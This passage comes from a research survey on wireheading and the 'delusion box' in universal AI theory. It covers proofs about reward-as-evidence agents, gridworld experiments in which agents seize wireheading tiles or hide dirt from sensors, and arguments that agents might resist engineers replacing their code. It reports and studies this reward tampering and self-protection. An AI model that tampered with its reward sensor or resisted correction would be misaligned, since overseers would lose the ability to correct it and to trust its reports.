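$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} C(u)\, u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the formula. The agent values each state by its current beliefs about the goal, so it gains nothing by changing the sensor's reading.

The main step of the proof is to show that an allowed action can't shift the agent's beliefs about the goal in a direction it can foresee. Take any state *s* that the action might lead to, and average the agent's later belief in a candidate *u* over the rewards it might receive there. By Bayes' rule, the average is

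$$C(u)\,\sum_r \frac{B(r \mid s)}{C(r \mid s)}\,[u(s) = r]$$

where the bracket is 1 if *u* gives the state a utility of *r* and 0 otherwise. The consistency condition makes *B*(*r* | *s*) equal to *C*(*r* | *s*), so the fraction is 1. Since *u* gives the state exactly one utility, only one bracket is 1 and the sum is 1. The average is therefore *C*(*u*), the agent's present belief. Replacing the average later belief in the formula for *V*(*a*) with *C*(*u*) gives the theorem.

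In the chess example, if the agent loses with the sensor unrigged, it has a 2/3 chance of becoming certain of $u_1$ and a 1/3 chance of becoming certain of $u_2$. Its average later belief in $u_1$ is therefore 2/3, the same as before. With the sensor rigged, that average is 0.

The agent can still learn, because the reward it receives changes its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not make you more confident that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. A self-deluding agent is like someone who decides to look while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

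An agent that maximised the theorem's formula directly, with no restriction on its actions, would never learn the goal if it never updated *C*. If it updated *C* after every reward, its goal would change at each step, so it would have a reason to stop itself from learning, as a realistic agent does. The restricted agent avoids this conflict because it plans using the beliefs it will hold later, and the formula only describes the outcome.

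### What the result costs

Designers need a prior over goals that matches the agent's reward forecasts wherever the sensor is intact. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving it from the forecasts. The designers place the agent in a few situations where they are sure the sensor is intact, record its forecasts, and solve for the weights *C*(*u*) that would produce them. In the chess example, the forecast for the draw doesn't help because both candidates predict 0, but the forecast for an honest loss gives the weights 2/3 and 1/3. In general, each state where the sensor is known to be intact supplies one equation for each possible reward. With seven rewards and ten candidate functions, two well-chosen states were enough to determine the weights.

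This method assumes a finite list of candidates that can reproduce the forecasts. Everitt and Hutter leave open what happens when no prior matches exactly. Designers could instead start from *C* and construct forecasts to match, but then they would have to specify how the sensor behaves in every state, tampered or not. Everitt and Hutter point out that designers who could do this could probably solve the problem directly by having the agent maximise the inner reward.

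The restriction on actions is also severe, because it applies to every state that an action could lead to, however unlikely. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action satisfies it. But a universal agent would give some weight to worlds in which an ordinary chess move breaks the sensor, so it might have no allowed action. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the condition could hold on average over states instead, but they don't prove that the theorem would still hold.

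Some tampering passes the test. Suppose the chess agent gives $u_1$ and $u_2$ equal probability, and its sensor reverses the sign of every reward. After a loss it expects −1 and 1 with equal probability, with or without the reversal, so *B* and *C* agree. But when the judge gives −1, the agent receives 1 and concludes that its designers want it to lose. The theorem shows only that the agent has no incentive to reverse the sensor. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the agent might still delude itself by accident, or that somebody else might tamper with it. They expect accidents to be rare because tampering usually takes deliberate effort and has drawbacks. In the model, however, reversing the sensor has no drawback, so the tie-breaking rule could select it.

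Another gap is that the state includes the sensor, so a candidate utility function can assign high utility to a rigged sensor for its own sake. For example, a candidate might set each state's utility to the number the sensor reports, and no reward could ever count against it. This is Cohen's camera hypothesis in another form. The theorem fully removes the motive to tamper only if no candidate depends on the sensor. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the troublesome candidates may have too little prior weight to matter. Cohen's argument casts doubt on this for very capable agents, which can represent such a goal in few extra bits.

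The theorem covers only one action, but the original delusion box matters mainly because the agent can use it for many steps. Everitt and Hutter left the extension to sequences of actions for later work.

### What its authors said later

A year later, Everitt and Hutter examined the wider idea of using reward as evidence and found that it was "no magic bullet". In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents in worlds where the observed reward is wrong in some states. One of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. The robot can cause this without intending to, so the assumption that sensors fail only through deliberate tampering no longer holds.

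If there is no limit on how rewards can be wrong, no agent can do well in every world. Each world has a mirror world in which every true reward *x* becomes 1 − *x*, but the errors also change, so the agent receives the same reports. Since the agent can't tell the two worlds apart, the more true reward its behavior earns in one, the less it earns in the other. The robot can't tell whether the shower is truly good and baking cakes is bad, or the reverse.

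An agent that treats reward as evidence can still fail when only a few states give false rewards. Suppose there are ten states, at most two of them give a false reward, and the agent can move freely between them. After visiting them all, the agent settles on the one its beliefs favour. But the same observed rewards could come from a world in which that state has a true reward of only 0.1, while the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. In that world, the agent loses 0.9 per step compared with an agent that knew the true rewards, and so does a plain reward-maximiser.

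In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proposed a remedy called decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so if the shower reports the maximum reward, no other evidence can contradict it. With decoupled feedback, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether showering is useful. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can check each state either from at least one place known to be safe or from more than 2*q* places, where *q* is the largest number of places that can distort reports. If only one place can distort them, three are enough, because at least two will report the true reward.

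This proof assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. A delusion box that altered everything the agent saw would break that assumption, and Everitt and colleagues list this case among their open questions.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, returned to the consistency condition and restated it as a test for policies that may run for many steps. The system now has two parts, an agent that plans and a reward predictor that learns the goal. A policy passes if the agent expects it to leave the predictor's average belief in every candidate goal unchanged. They still credited the test with removing the direct incentive to corrupt the data, but they listed several drawbacks:

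- Both parts have to reason by Bayes' rule, which is often too expensive to compute.
- The system still needs decoupled feedback to learn the right goal.
- In some cases no policy passes.

The last problem can arise when the agent knows more than the predictor. Suppose the agent has read the tournament rules and knows that a loss earns −1. It expects an honest loss to raise the predictor's belief in $u_1$ from 2/3 to 1, so it fails the test. Everitt and Hutter also considered merging the two parts into one Bayesian agent. Such an agent can't expect any policy to shift its beliefs on average, so every policy passes and the test is unnecessary. They were unsure which design would be easier to build.

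By 2021, Everitt and colleagues had warned that an agent that learns the goal directly in this way depends heavily on its designers' assumptions. It needs a rule that gives the probability of each piece of feedback under each possible goal. The agent can't learn this rule from experience, because it never observes the true goal. One common rule assumes that the feedback comes from a person acting more or less rationally, but that assumption doesn't hold for feedback the agent has corrupted.

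They also described a second design, which avoids that rule. The agent pursues the goal that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. A chess agent would predict what the judge would have reported if the agent had played normally and left its sensor alone. Setting the sensor to 1 wouldn't change that prediction, so the agent would gain nothing by doing it. However, the agent must understand cause and effect well enough to predict events that never happened, and it may disregard real corrections. Suppose a cleaning robot tries a new fluid that damages the floor, and its owner tells it to stop. Under the harmless policy, the robot would never have used the fluid and the owner would never have objected, so the robot may ignore the instruction.

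## What do small working versions of these agents do?

The results so far concern agents that no computer can run. Researchers have also built small agents that imitate them in simple worlds, some of which contain something like a delusion box. Several of the experiments use AIXIjs, the browser program in which Aslanides showed that some knowledge-seekers become fixated on noise.

### How AIXIjs replaces the incomputable parts

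The world in AIXIjs is a grid of squares, usually ten by ten, on which the agent can move in four directions or stand still. Some squares are walls, and one of the others holds a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 on 75% of the steps the agent spends there. Each step on an empty square gives a reward of −1. The agent sees only which of the four neighbouring squares are walls, so it can't recognise the dispenser until it receives a reward from it.

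The AIXIjs agent considers one candidate world for each square where the dispenser might be, at most 100 in all, instead of every possible program. In this version, it already knows where the walls are, so the candidates differ only in the dispenser's position. Their lengths as programs give no useful reason to favour one over another, so the agent starts with equal belief in all of them and then learns by Bayes' rule. Each time it stands on a square and gets no reward, its belief that the dispenser is there falls to a quarter of what it was, relative to the other candidates. After four such steps on the same square, that relative belief is 1/256 of its starting value.

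The list of candidate worlds has to be short. On a six-by-six grid, a list of every arrangement of walls and empty squares would contain 2³⁶ worlds, about 70 billion, too many for an ordinary computer's memory. The model with separate beliefs about each square, which Aslanides also used for the knowledge-seekers, needs no such list, so the agent can start without a map.

To plan, AIXIjs uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some of the possible futures instead of working through them all. At each step the agent typically simulates 600 futures, each six steps long, and draws the world's responses from its current beliefs. According to Aslanides and colleagues, the search picks each simulated action by the formula

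$$a = \arg\max_{a}\left(\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}\right)$$

Here *m* is the planning horizon, α and β are the lowest and highest possible rewards, and *T* is the number of times the search has reached a history. $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward over the sampled futures that begin with action *a*. The first term favours actions that have done well in earlier samples, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely tried. The constant *C* sets the balance between them. After the last sample, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

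Five actions over six steps give 15,625 possible plans, so 600 samples cover less than 4% of them. A typical run lasts 200 steps and takes about ten seconds on a desktop computer.

Even this crude version shows some of AIXI's known weaknesses. Aslanides gave one agent a dogmatic prior, under which the squares next to it were very probably traps where it would lose 5 points of reward per step forever. It lost only 1 point per step by waiting in the corner, so it stayed there for the whole run, although the world contained no traps.

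### The wireheading tile

Aslanides added a blue tile to the grid for the wireheading demonstration. Once the agent steps on it, every later reward is the largest whole number that JavaScript can handle safely, about 10¹⁶. The tile resembles a delusion box that falsifies only the reward, except that its effect is permanent after one visit.

At first the agent explores normally, looking for the dispenser. When the blue tile comes within its six-step horizon, it stops looking and heads straight for the tile. From then on every action brings the same enormous reward, and the agent does nothing useful.

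The theory predicts this result, but the demonstration's setup makes any other result unlikely. The tile is part of the agent's model of the world, so the agent has no doubt that tampering is possible. The reward for tampering is also so large that the agent hardly needs to plan. Without tampering, it can earn at most 600 in six steps. If just one of the 600 sampled futures reaches the tile, the average for that future's first action is at least 10¹⁶/600, or more than 10¹³, which is enough to decide the agent's choice.

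With a reward of this size, an exact planner would head for the tile even if it assigned less than a one-in-a-trillion probability to the tile working. A sampling planner would ignore the tile, because it plans using worlds sampled from its beliefs, and 600 samples would almost never include a world that improbable.

### Tampering with rewards and observations

Majha and colleagues extended the demonstration to other kinds of tampering, on grids from 7 to 20 squares wide. Besides Aslanides's tile, they built three others:

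- One rewrites the reward function, so that every state earns the maximum reward.
- One replaces the agent's observations, so that it always appears to be surrounded by gold, the most rewarding thing it can see.
- One rewrites the function that turns squares into observations, so that every square looks as if it contains gold.

The simulated agents used all four kinds of tile, as Majha and colleagues had predicted from diagrams of what an agent's actions can affect. The diagrams also imply that an agent whose reward doesn't depend on its observations, like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, has no reason to falsify them. But Majha and colleagues report no run in which such an agent could use an observation tile. That run would have tested the less obvious prediction, that the agent ignores the tile.

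Majha and colleagues write that agents with limited computing power sometimes failed to identify the opportunity to tamper, but tampered consistently once the planning horizon was long enough. They give neither the horizons nor the success rates.

A calculation shows how a planner can miss the tile. Suppose the tile lies at the end of a straight corridor, and that one of the agent's five actions moves it towards the tile, one moves it away, and three leave it where it is. Suppose the planner tries 600 random six-step plans, which is roughly what the tree search does before any sample has found a reward.

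| Steps to the tile | Plans that reach it, out of 15,625 | Chance that at least one of 600 random plans reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 179 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20 | 54% |
| 6 | 1 | 4% |
| 7 or more | 0 | 0 |

A longer horizon brings more distant tiles within range and gives a random plan more time to reach a near one by chance. When the tile gives a reward of 10¹⁶, one plan that reaches it is enough, so a longer horizon always helps the agent find it. Aslanides found that with ordinary rewards, lengthening the horizon made little difference by itself, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially and the agent needs far more samples to compare them accurately.

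The horizon mattered more in another of Aslanides's worlds, where the agent could take a reward of 4 immediately or pass it up repeatedly to collect 1,000 every six steps. An agent that already knew this world found the better policy if it planned at least six steps ahead, and otherwise chose a worse one.

Thompson sampling, which should make an exact universal agent more likely to discover a delusion box, also works less well when the planning horizon is short. In AIXIjs, if the agent picks a candidate world in which the dispenser is beyond that horizon, it can't plan a route there and does nothing useful. In 50 runs, the agent never found the dispenser in the first 50 steps.

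### When is an agent vulnerable to wireheading?

Majha and colleagues also propose a formal definition of vulnerability. They call an agent dualistic if its actions can influence only the state of the world, as AIXI's do. An agent is partially embedded if its actions can also influence other things, such as its rewards, observations or beliefs. For an environment program *q*, let $\Pi_D(q)$ be the set of policies for the dualistic agent and $\Pi_P(q)$ the set for the partially embedded one. The partially embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if

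$$\Pi_D(q) \neq \Pi_P(q)$$

and strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common. Each condition must hold in every "non-simple" environment, meaning one in which neither set contains all the possible policies. Majha and colleagues interpret this to mean that a vulnerable agent may sometimes wirehead and a strongly vulnerable one always does, but they say it is unclear how to tell the two apart reliably.

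Under this definition, an agent is wireheading if access to its own parts changes what it does, even if the change isn't harmful. A cleaning robot that wipes its own camera lens changes how it observes the room, which a dualistic agent can't do. The robot would therefore count as wireheading, even though wiping the lens is useful. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may include desirable cases, such as an agent that improves its own observation function.

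In another respect, the definition is too narrow. It requires a difference in every non-simple environment, so an agent that used a delusion box in all but one of them would not count as vulnerable.

### Smaller rewards and learning by trial

An agent can go wrong even when rewards are far smaller than 10¹⁶. In their work on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues used AIXIjs to run simpler agents on a grid of 25 squares. A goal square had a true reward of 0.9, while one corrupt square reported a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The agents had no model of the world and learned about the squares by visiting them.

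One agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. It spent almost all its time on the corrupt square. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, with one goal square on the grid, its average observed reward was 0.92 and its average true reward was below 0.01.

Everitt and colleagues compared it with a quantilising agent, which picks at random from the squares that report a reward above some level and then stays on the one it picks. With four goal squares, four of the five high-reward squares report their reward accurately, so this agent should average a true reward of about 0.72. In the runs it got between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the settings. With only one goal square it should average 0.45, but it got between 0.05 and 0.38. Choosing at random therefore protects the agent only when accurate high-reward squares outnumber corrupt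 ones.

The tomato-watering world in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds, is closer to the original delusion box. The agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and it can step onto a square that makes them all look watered. Two neural-network agents, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect a high reward there but scored badly on a separate measure of what the designers wanted.

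In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a robot that could either remove dirt or hide it from a cheap sensor. A neural network trained only on the sensor's reward learned to hide the dirt, and it reached almost the maximum reward without ever achieving the true objective. Osei then penalised the specific behaviours that fooled the sensor, which stopped them and restored much of the cleaning. This works only if the designers already know which behaviours to penalise.

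### An agent that tampers when it need not give up its task

In these worlds, tampering pays better than the task. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a case in which the best plan includes both. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for a reward of up to 1. It also has three needs, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that grow over time. They fall when the agent sees something new, picks up an object or opens the door. If *h* is the list of needs, the agent's extra reward at each step is the drop in its total drive *D*:

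$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}), \qquad D(h) = \sum_k h_k^2$$

Over an episode, these rewards sum to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Each need starts at 0.5, so the sum can never exceed 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Metoyer gave the agent a button that sets all three needs to 0. An agent that presses it on the first step collects the whole 0.75 and can then earn more only by reaching the goal.

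Metoyer calculated that, with the button available, an agent can solve the task, press the button once or twice, and collect at least 1.46 on every layout checked. An agent that doesn't solve the task can get at most 0.75. A perfect planner would therefore tamper briefly and still solve the task.

The trained agents mostly failed to solve the task when the button was present. Metoyer trained them with PPO, a standard method that gradually shifts a neural network towards actions that turned out better than expected. Without the button, 71 of 80 training runs solved the task, but with it only 2 of 80 did. In a second task, all 20 runs succeeded without the button and none of 20 did with it, fewer than the 6 of 20 Metoyer had predicted.

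These agents don't seem to have learned that wireheading is advantageous. They chose among their seven actions almost at random, and when their needs grew slowly, they pressed the button on 6% to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected by chance. But these presses were enough to keep their needs low, and the agents never learned the rest of the task. A penalty of 0.1 for each press restored task performance in all 20 runs, but a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3.

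Statement 1 doesn't cover this failure, because it compares using the box with honest work and assumes that the agent can find the better plan. Limited agents may overlook a device that a universal agent would use forever, as some did in AIXIjs, or abandon their task for one that a universal agent would use only briefly.

### Which of the 2011 claims have these experiments tested?

In 2025, Africa and Ting still described empirical demonstrations of wireheading as limited. The table compares Ring and Orseau's main claims with the experiments on small agents.

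| Claim | What the experiments show |
|---|---|
| A reward-seeker that is sure of the box uses it | AIXIjs agents do so when their planner finds the tile |
| It starts to use the box when its belief passes a threshold | No run varied the agent's belief |
| Goal-seekers and prediction-seekers use the box | No direct test, though the agents that saw false gold come close to the first case |
| A knowledge-seeker does not keep using the box | No test with a box, only with a source of noise |
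| A reward-seeker with a box acts like a survival agent | No test |

The threshold would be easy to test. Designers could give the agent two groups of candidate worlds, one in which the blue tile works and one in which it is an ordinary square, and vary the agent's initial belief that the tile works. They would also need to cap the tile's reward at 100, the same as the dispenser's. Suppose the agent stands on the dispenser, where it averages 75 per step, with the tile next to it and six steps left. If a failed trial loses only one step's reward, an exact planner should try the tile when its belief that the tile works exceeds one third.

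AIXIjs may need checking. In one of Aslanides's experiments, two knowledge-seeking agents that ignored reward collected more reward than the reward-seeking agent, although all three had the same settings. Aslanides could not explain this and thought a bug in the planner was possible but unlikely.

Testing the survival claim would need a new kind of world, because nothing in AIXIjs can replace the agent's program. The nearest thing is a trap square, where the agent is stuck forever and loses reward at every step, but its planner still works. Designers could add a moving hazard that swaps the planner for a simpleton and cuts the reward to 0. If Statement 6 is right, a reward-seeker that has already visited the blue tile will then dodge the hazard just as an agent whose only goal is to keep its program would.

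## Do the results hold when the agent is part of the world it models?

An embedded agent is physically part of the world it acts on, as a cleaning robot's computer is part of the building it cleans. AIXI's definition places the agent outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. They call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world.

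The separation limits what AIXI can believe. Its prior includes only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable. A program describing a world containing an exact copy of AIXI would have to compute AIXI's actions, so the prior contains no such program.

The separation also affects planning, because equation (3) assumes the agent will take the best available action at every later step. AIXI can give some probability to its observations ending, but it can't foresee a future in which they continue while another program chooses its actions. Orseau and Ring point out that a Gödel machine can't predict outside changes to its code either.

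### Which parts of the delusion argument depend on this?

The argument that the agent uses the box is largely unaffected, because the box is an ordinary part of the environment that AIXI can learn about.

The prediction-seeker can still become confident in the delusion box while knowing almost nothing true about the world behind it. The bound on its errors assumed that the true program has some weight in the prior. In a world that contains the agent itself, that weight is zero and the bound no longer holds. But all programs with a box correctly predict a constant output, even those that describe the world behind the box wrongly. The knowledge-seeker is worse off, because it wants the accurate description that its prior lacks.

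The survival results depend much more on how the agent is defined. Ring and Orseau derived them for the fully modifiable agent, which runs on an outside oracle and, unlike AIXI, can foresee its own replacement.

If an engineer came to remove a working delusion box, plain AIXI could foresee that its commands would stop working and its reward would fall, so it would have a reason to interfere. If the engineer came instead to replace AIXI's code with a simpleton, AIXI would expect to go on choosing its own actions afterwards and to keep the box at maximum reward. It would have no reason to stop the engineer unless its history suggested that such replacements lower reward. The dualism objection therefore weakens Ring and Orseau's claim about protecting code more than it weakens Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's claim about protecting a camera.

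### The falling weight

The best-known illustration is Yudkowsky's prediction, quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem*, that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". If a robot run by AIXI can release a heavy weight hanging over its computer, AIXI can predict the fall and the smashed casing, but its equations still have it choosing the best action at the next step.

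AIXI can still expect a bad result without understanding the cause. Its prior includes programs in which every reward is 0 after the weight falls, and if it considered these likely enough, it would leave the weight alone. It also explores only when it expects to gain. A reward-seeker with a working box already receives a reward of 1 at every step, so it has nothing to gain from releasing the weight, though it may not move out of the way either. Yudkowsky's prediction fits a dualistic knowledge-seeker better, because that agent values an outcome it can't predict.

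*The Problem with AIXI* describes a remedy from Hutter in which a person watches the agent and lowers its reward as soon as it starts to lift the anvil. AIXI could then learn to avoid the danger without knowing that it runs on a computer. The delusion box defeats this remedy because it replaces the lowered reward with a 1 before the agent receives it.

### When the world can rewrite the agent's memory

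The definition of AIXI also assumes that nothing can tamper with the agent's history. Orseau and Ring dropped this assumption in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, but did not let the environment change the agent's code. At each step, their environment gives the agent a complete history, which may be false, and the agent acts as if it were true.

The agent could detect some forgeries if it checked. It can work out what it would have done at each step, so a history that contains any other action must be false. But an environment can forge a history that passes this test. For example, it can let the history grow by 100 steps, delete the last 50, change the final remaining observation and continue from there. Every action left in the history is one the agent would have taken. Orseau and Ring proved that the number of such forgeries can grow in proportion to the agent's age.

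A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that some environments could still fool the prediction-seeker and the reward-seeker without limit. In some worlds these agents settle into behaviour that a program can compute, so an environment can prepare two false pasts, one in which every observation was 0 and one in which every observation was 1, and switch between them at every step. The knowledge-seeker's actions never become predictable in this way, so an environment can fool it only a limited number of times. They acknowledge a gap in this last argument, since an environment might be able to disguise a true history by some simple transformation.

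They also proved that an agent sometimes has to act at random. A world with two actions could keep resetting the agent's memory to the same state and give a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the first one it took in that state. A deterministic agent, such as AIXI, always takes the same action with the same memory, so it gets 0 forever. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin averages 0.5.

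The reward-seeker still has a motive to use a delusion box, but other people can interfere by editing its memory. If engineers deleted every trace of the box from the robot's memory, its estimate of P(DB) would fall, and it might go back to cleaning until it found the box again. Orseau and Ring suggest that editing memory could be a particularly effective way to change an advanced agent's behaviour.

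An agent that knows its memory can change has another way to delude itself. In Orseau and Ring's equations for such an agent, utility depends on what the next memory state contains. A reward-seeker therefore gains from any action that makes the world write a reward of 1 there, so its memory works like a second delusion box. The model cannot be used to study whether the agent protects its code, because nothing in the model can change that code.

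### When the world computes the agent

Orseau and Ring's other 2012 paper, on space-time embedded intelligence, goes furthest. It first moves both code and memory into the environment but keeps the oracle. Such an agent can predict, for example, that people will update its code to support new sensors. The paper then removes the oracle, so that the environment computes the agent along with everything else and determines how much computing time it gets. The value of a history becomes

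$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

where $\pi_t$ is the pattern of bits that makes up the agent at step *t*, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on that step. Unlike equation (3), this equation has no maximum in it. The only choice is that of the first program, $\pi_1$, which can't exceed a fixed length. The designers make this choice, and the laws of the world determine what follows.

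The delusion prediction still holds, in a different form. If utility is the number in a reward cell among the agent's bits, the best first program is the one that puts a 1 there and keeps it there longest. Whether that program also defends itself depends on the limit on program length. Suppose a 50-bit program fills the cell with a 1 but survives for about 100 steps, while a 5,000-bit program also avoids threats and survives for 10,000. The designers have to use the shorter program if the limit is 1,000 bits, but they do better with the longer one if the limit is 10,000 bits and later steps still count for enough.

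Orseau and Ring also allow utility to depend on the whole environment, for example on the number of live cells in an entire Game of Life grid. If utility depended directly on the state of the floor, faking a reward cell would not increase it.

They offer this equation as a definition of intelligence and prove no theorem about delusion or survival. Wyeth and Hutter write that it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory because it assumes so little. To work out what the best program does, one would need to know ρ, which here stands for the laws of the actual universe.

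The equation also leaves open how an embedded program should reason about itself, because it just selects whichever program scores best. Fallenstein and Soares worked on that question for the same kind of agent. *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, describes one failure in which faulty reasoning lets an agent put off an important task forever. A robot that relied on its later self to bolt the door against the engineer could repeat this reasoning at every step and never bolt it. So an agent with a reason to protect its code might still fail to protect it.

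### An agent that predicts its own actions

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, explains why smaller accidents don't teach AIXI what a falling weight would do, using the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Its history records the wrong actions as if it had chosen them, and the programs it uses to model the world predict only observations, so none of them becomes more probable by predicting that the room causes mistakes.

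The obvious repair is for the agent to predict its own actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the simplest version, which they call joint AIXI. Their test world has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward at each step equals the action. This is almost a delusion box, because the agent chooses its own reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI, unlike ordinary AIXI, never becomes reliably certain that the next reward will match its action.

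This only slightly weakens the delusion prediction. The action sequences that cause trouble are not computable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. An agent that asks for a reward of 1 every time produces a very simple sequence and would learn that doing so works. They also proved that if the agent's probabilities are scaled up to add to 1, it learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Ring and Orseau's box is deterministic, so this covers a box attached to a deterministic world. But joint AIXI still plans as if it will choose the best action at every later step, so it has no more reason than AIXI to protect its code.

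A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that predicts the output of programs, including programs that consult the device. It addresses the mismatch between an uncomputable agent and computable worlds. With the oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so its prior can include worlds that contain the agent. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, though it still assumes unlimited computation.

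Wyeth's own design, self-reflective AIXI, uses such an oracle and plans only its present action:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma_i r_i \;\Big|\; h\,a\Big]$$

Here ξ covers the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. The agent chooses *a* and predicts everything after it, including its own later behaviour. The agent in Equation (4) does something similar by reading its next program, but the agent here can infer changes to itself from its actions.

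Suppose the robot has a delusion box that gives it a reward of 1 in a safe room. In a second room, radiation garbles 30% of its commands, and each garbled command brings a reward of 0. AIXI values both rooms at 1 per step. Once self-reflective AIXI has learned the pattern, it values the second room at 0.7 and stays out. Wyeth argues that the agent's estimates become correct if the oracle can handle the world, the agent and the interference, and if the interference leaves every action some minimum chance of occurring.

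Of the 2025 proposals, this one does most to restore the prediction that the agent protects itself. A robot that had received less reward during temporary software changes would have a reason to resist a permanent one, though it would still have to generalise from the temporary cases.

The design can also discourage tampering that takes several steps, because the agent may not trust itself to finish. Wyeth gives the example of an agent that could easily swim to a better island but isn't certain that it would choose to swim instead of sink once in the water, so it may never jump in and find out. Similarly, if a robot earns 0.4 by honest work, 1 by successful tampering, and nothing with its sensor half dismantled, it starts tampering only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that it will finish. This doesn't discourage the use of a delusion box that works in one step. Wyeth tried to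 prove that an agent with enough trust in itself behaves almost optimally, but has marked the theorem as broken because the proof underestimates the value of actions the agent doesn't take.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and predicts its own behaviour beyond that, can fail to converge on the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even when its prior includes the true universe. The paper's agents avoid this if their planning depth grows without limit. Their prior covers whole universes that contain the agent, and the reflective universal inductor plays the role of the oracle. The paper explicitly excludes the possibility that the agent or its environment might modify the agent's policy, so its results don't show whether the agent would protect its code.

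Being part of the world it models affects whether the agent uses the delusion box, because an embedded agent treats its own actions as evidence about which universe it lives in. With a suitably dogmatic prior, the agent could treat its decision to program the box as evidence that it lives in a universe without reward, and so never program it.

The agent's choices are also evidence about other agents like it. In the paper's main example, two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so they cooperate.

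The same reasoning could keep a robot out of the delusion box. Suppose 100 identical robots each average a reward of 0.4 by cleaning honestly, and engineers will recall them all, leaving them with no reward, if more than half use the box. A robot that treats the others' choices as independent of its own, and expects them to stay honest, uses the box and expects a reward of 1. An embedded robot expects the other 99 to do whatever it does, so it expects that using the box would lead to a recall, and it keeps cleaning.

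## Do trained AI systems behave like these idealised agents?

The agents described so far, embedded or not, maximise reward or some other utility because their equations require it. Developers instead build today's AI systems by starting with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and changing the weights until the network's outputs score well. They do not specify what the finished network should maximise.

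The argument that an agent will use a delusion box requires four things of the agent:

- It plans, by comparing the futures that its actions might lead to.
- It represents its reward signal.
- It values that signal, and would give up the task to get it.
- It has come to believe that it can alter the signal.

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker meets the first three conditions by definition, and they assumed it had learned enough to meet the fourth. A trained network may fail any of the four.

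### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, written in 2022, makes the case that trained networks generally won't value reward. A later note in the essay limits it to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network directly after each attempt. In the simplest of these, REINFORCE, the network takes action *a* after history *h* with probability π(*a* | *h*), a training program assigns a reward *r*, and the weights θ change by

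$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely. The baseline *b* is usually an average of recent rewards, and η sets the size of the step. The update makes an action more likely if it received more reward than usual, and less likely if it received less.

In this formula, the reward is an input to the training program. The network need not receive it, whereas AIXI observes its reward at every step. A network could complete training without ever representing the reward.

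Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever the cleaning robot puts litter in a bin. On Turner's account, each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognising litter and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but it has no motive to press it because training has never strengthened thoughts about the button. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward, so this robot is not a reward optimizer.

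Turner adds that an intelligent robot might avoid the reward button. If it wants litter in bins, it can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing until it stopped collecting litter. Similarly, a realistic agent keeps its utility function because it can foresee that changing it would lead it to stop pursuing its current goals.

Textbook proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy assume that the learner keeps trying every action. Turner objects that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself, so the proofs have little bearing on real agents. If a robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of tampering with its reward on each attempt at a task, then after a million attempts there is a 99.9% chance that it has never tampered, so tampering has never been reinforced. If a robot presses its reward button by accident early in training, the learning formula will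 make it press again. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can understand the consequences of pressing it.

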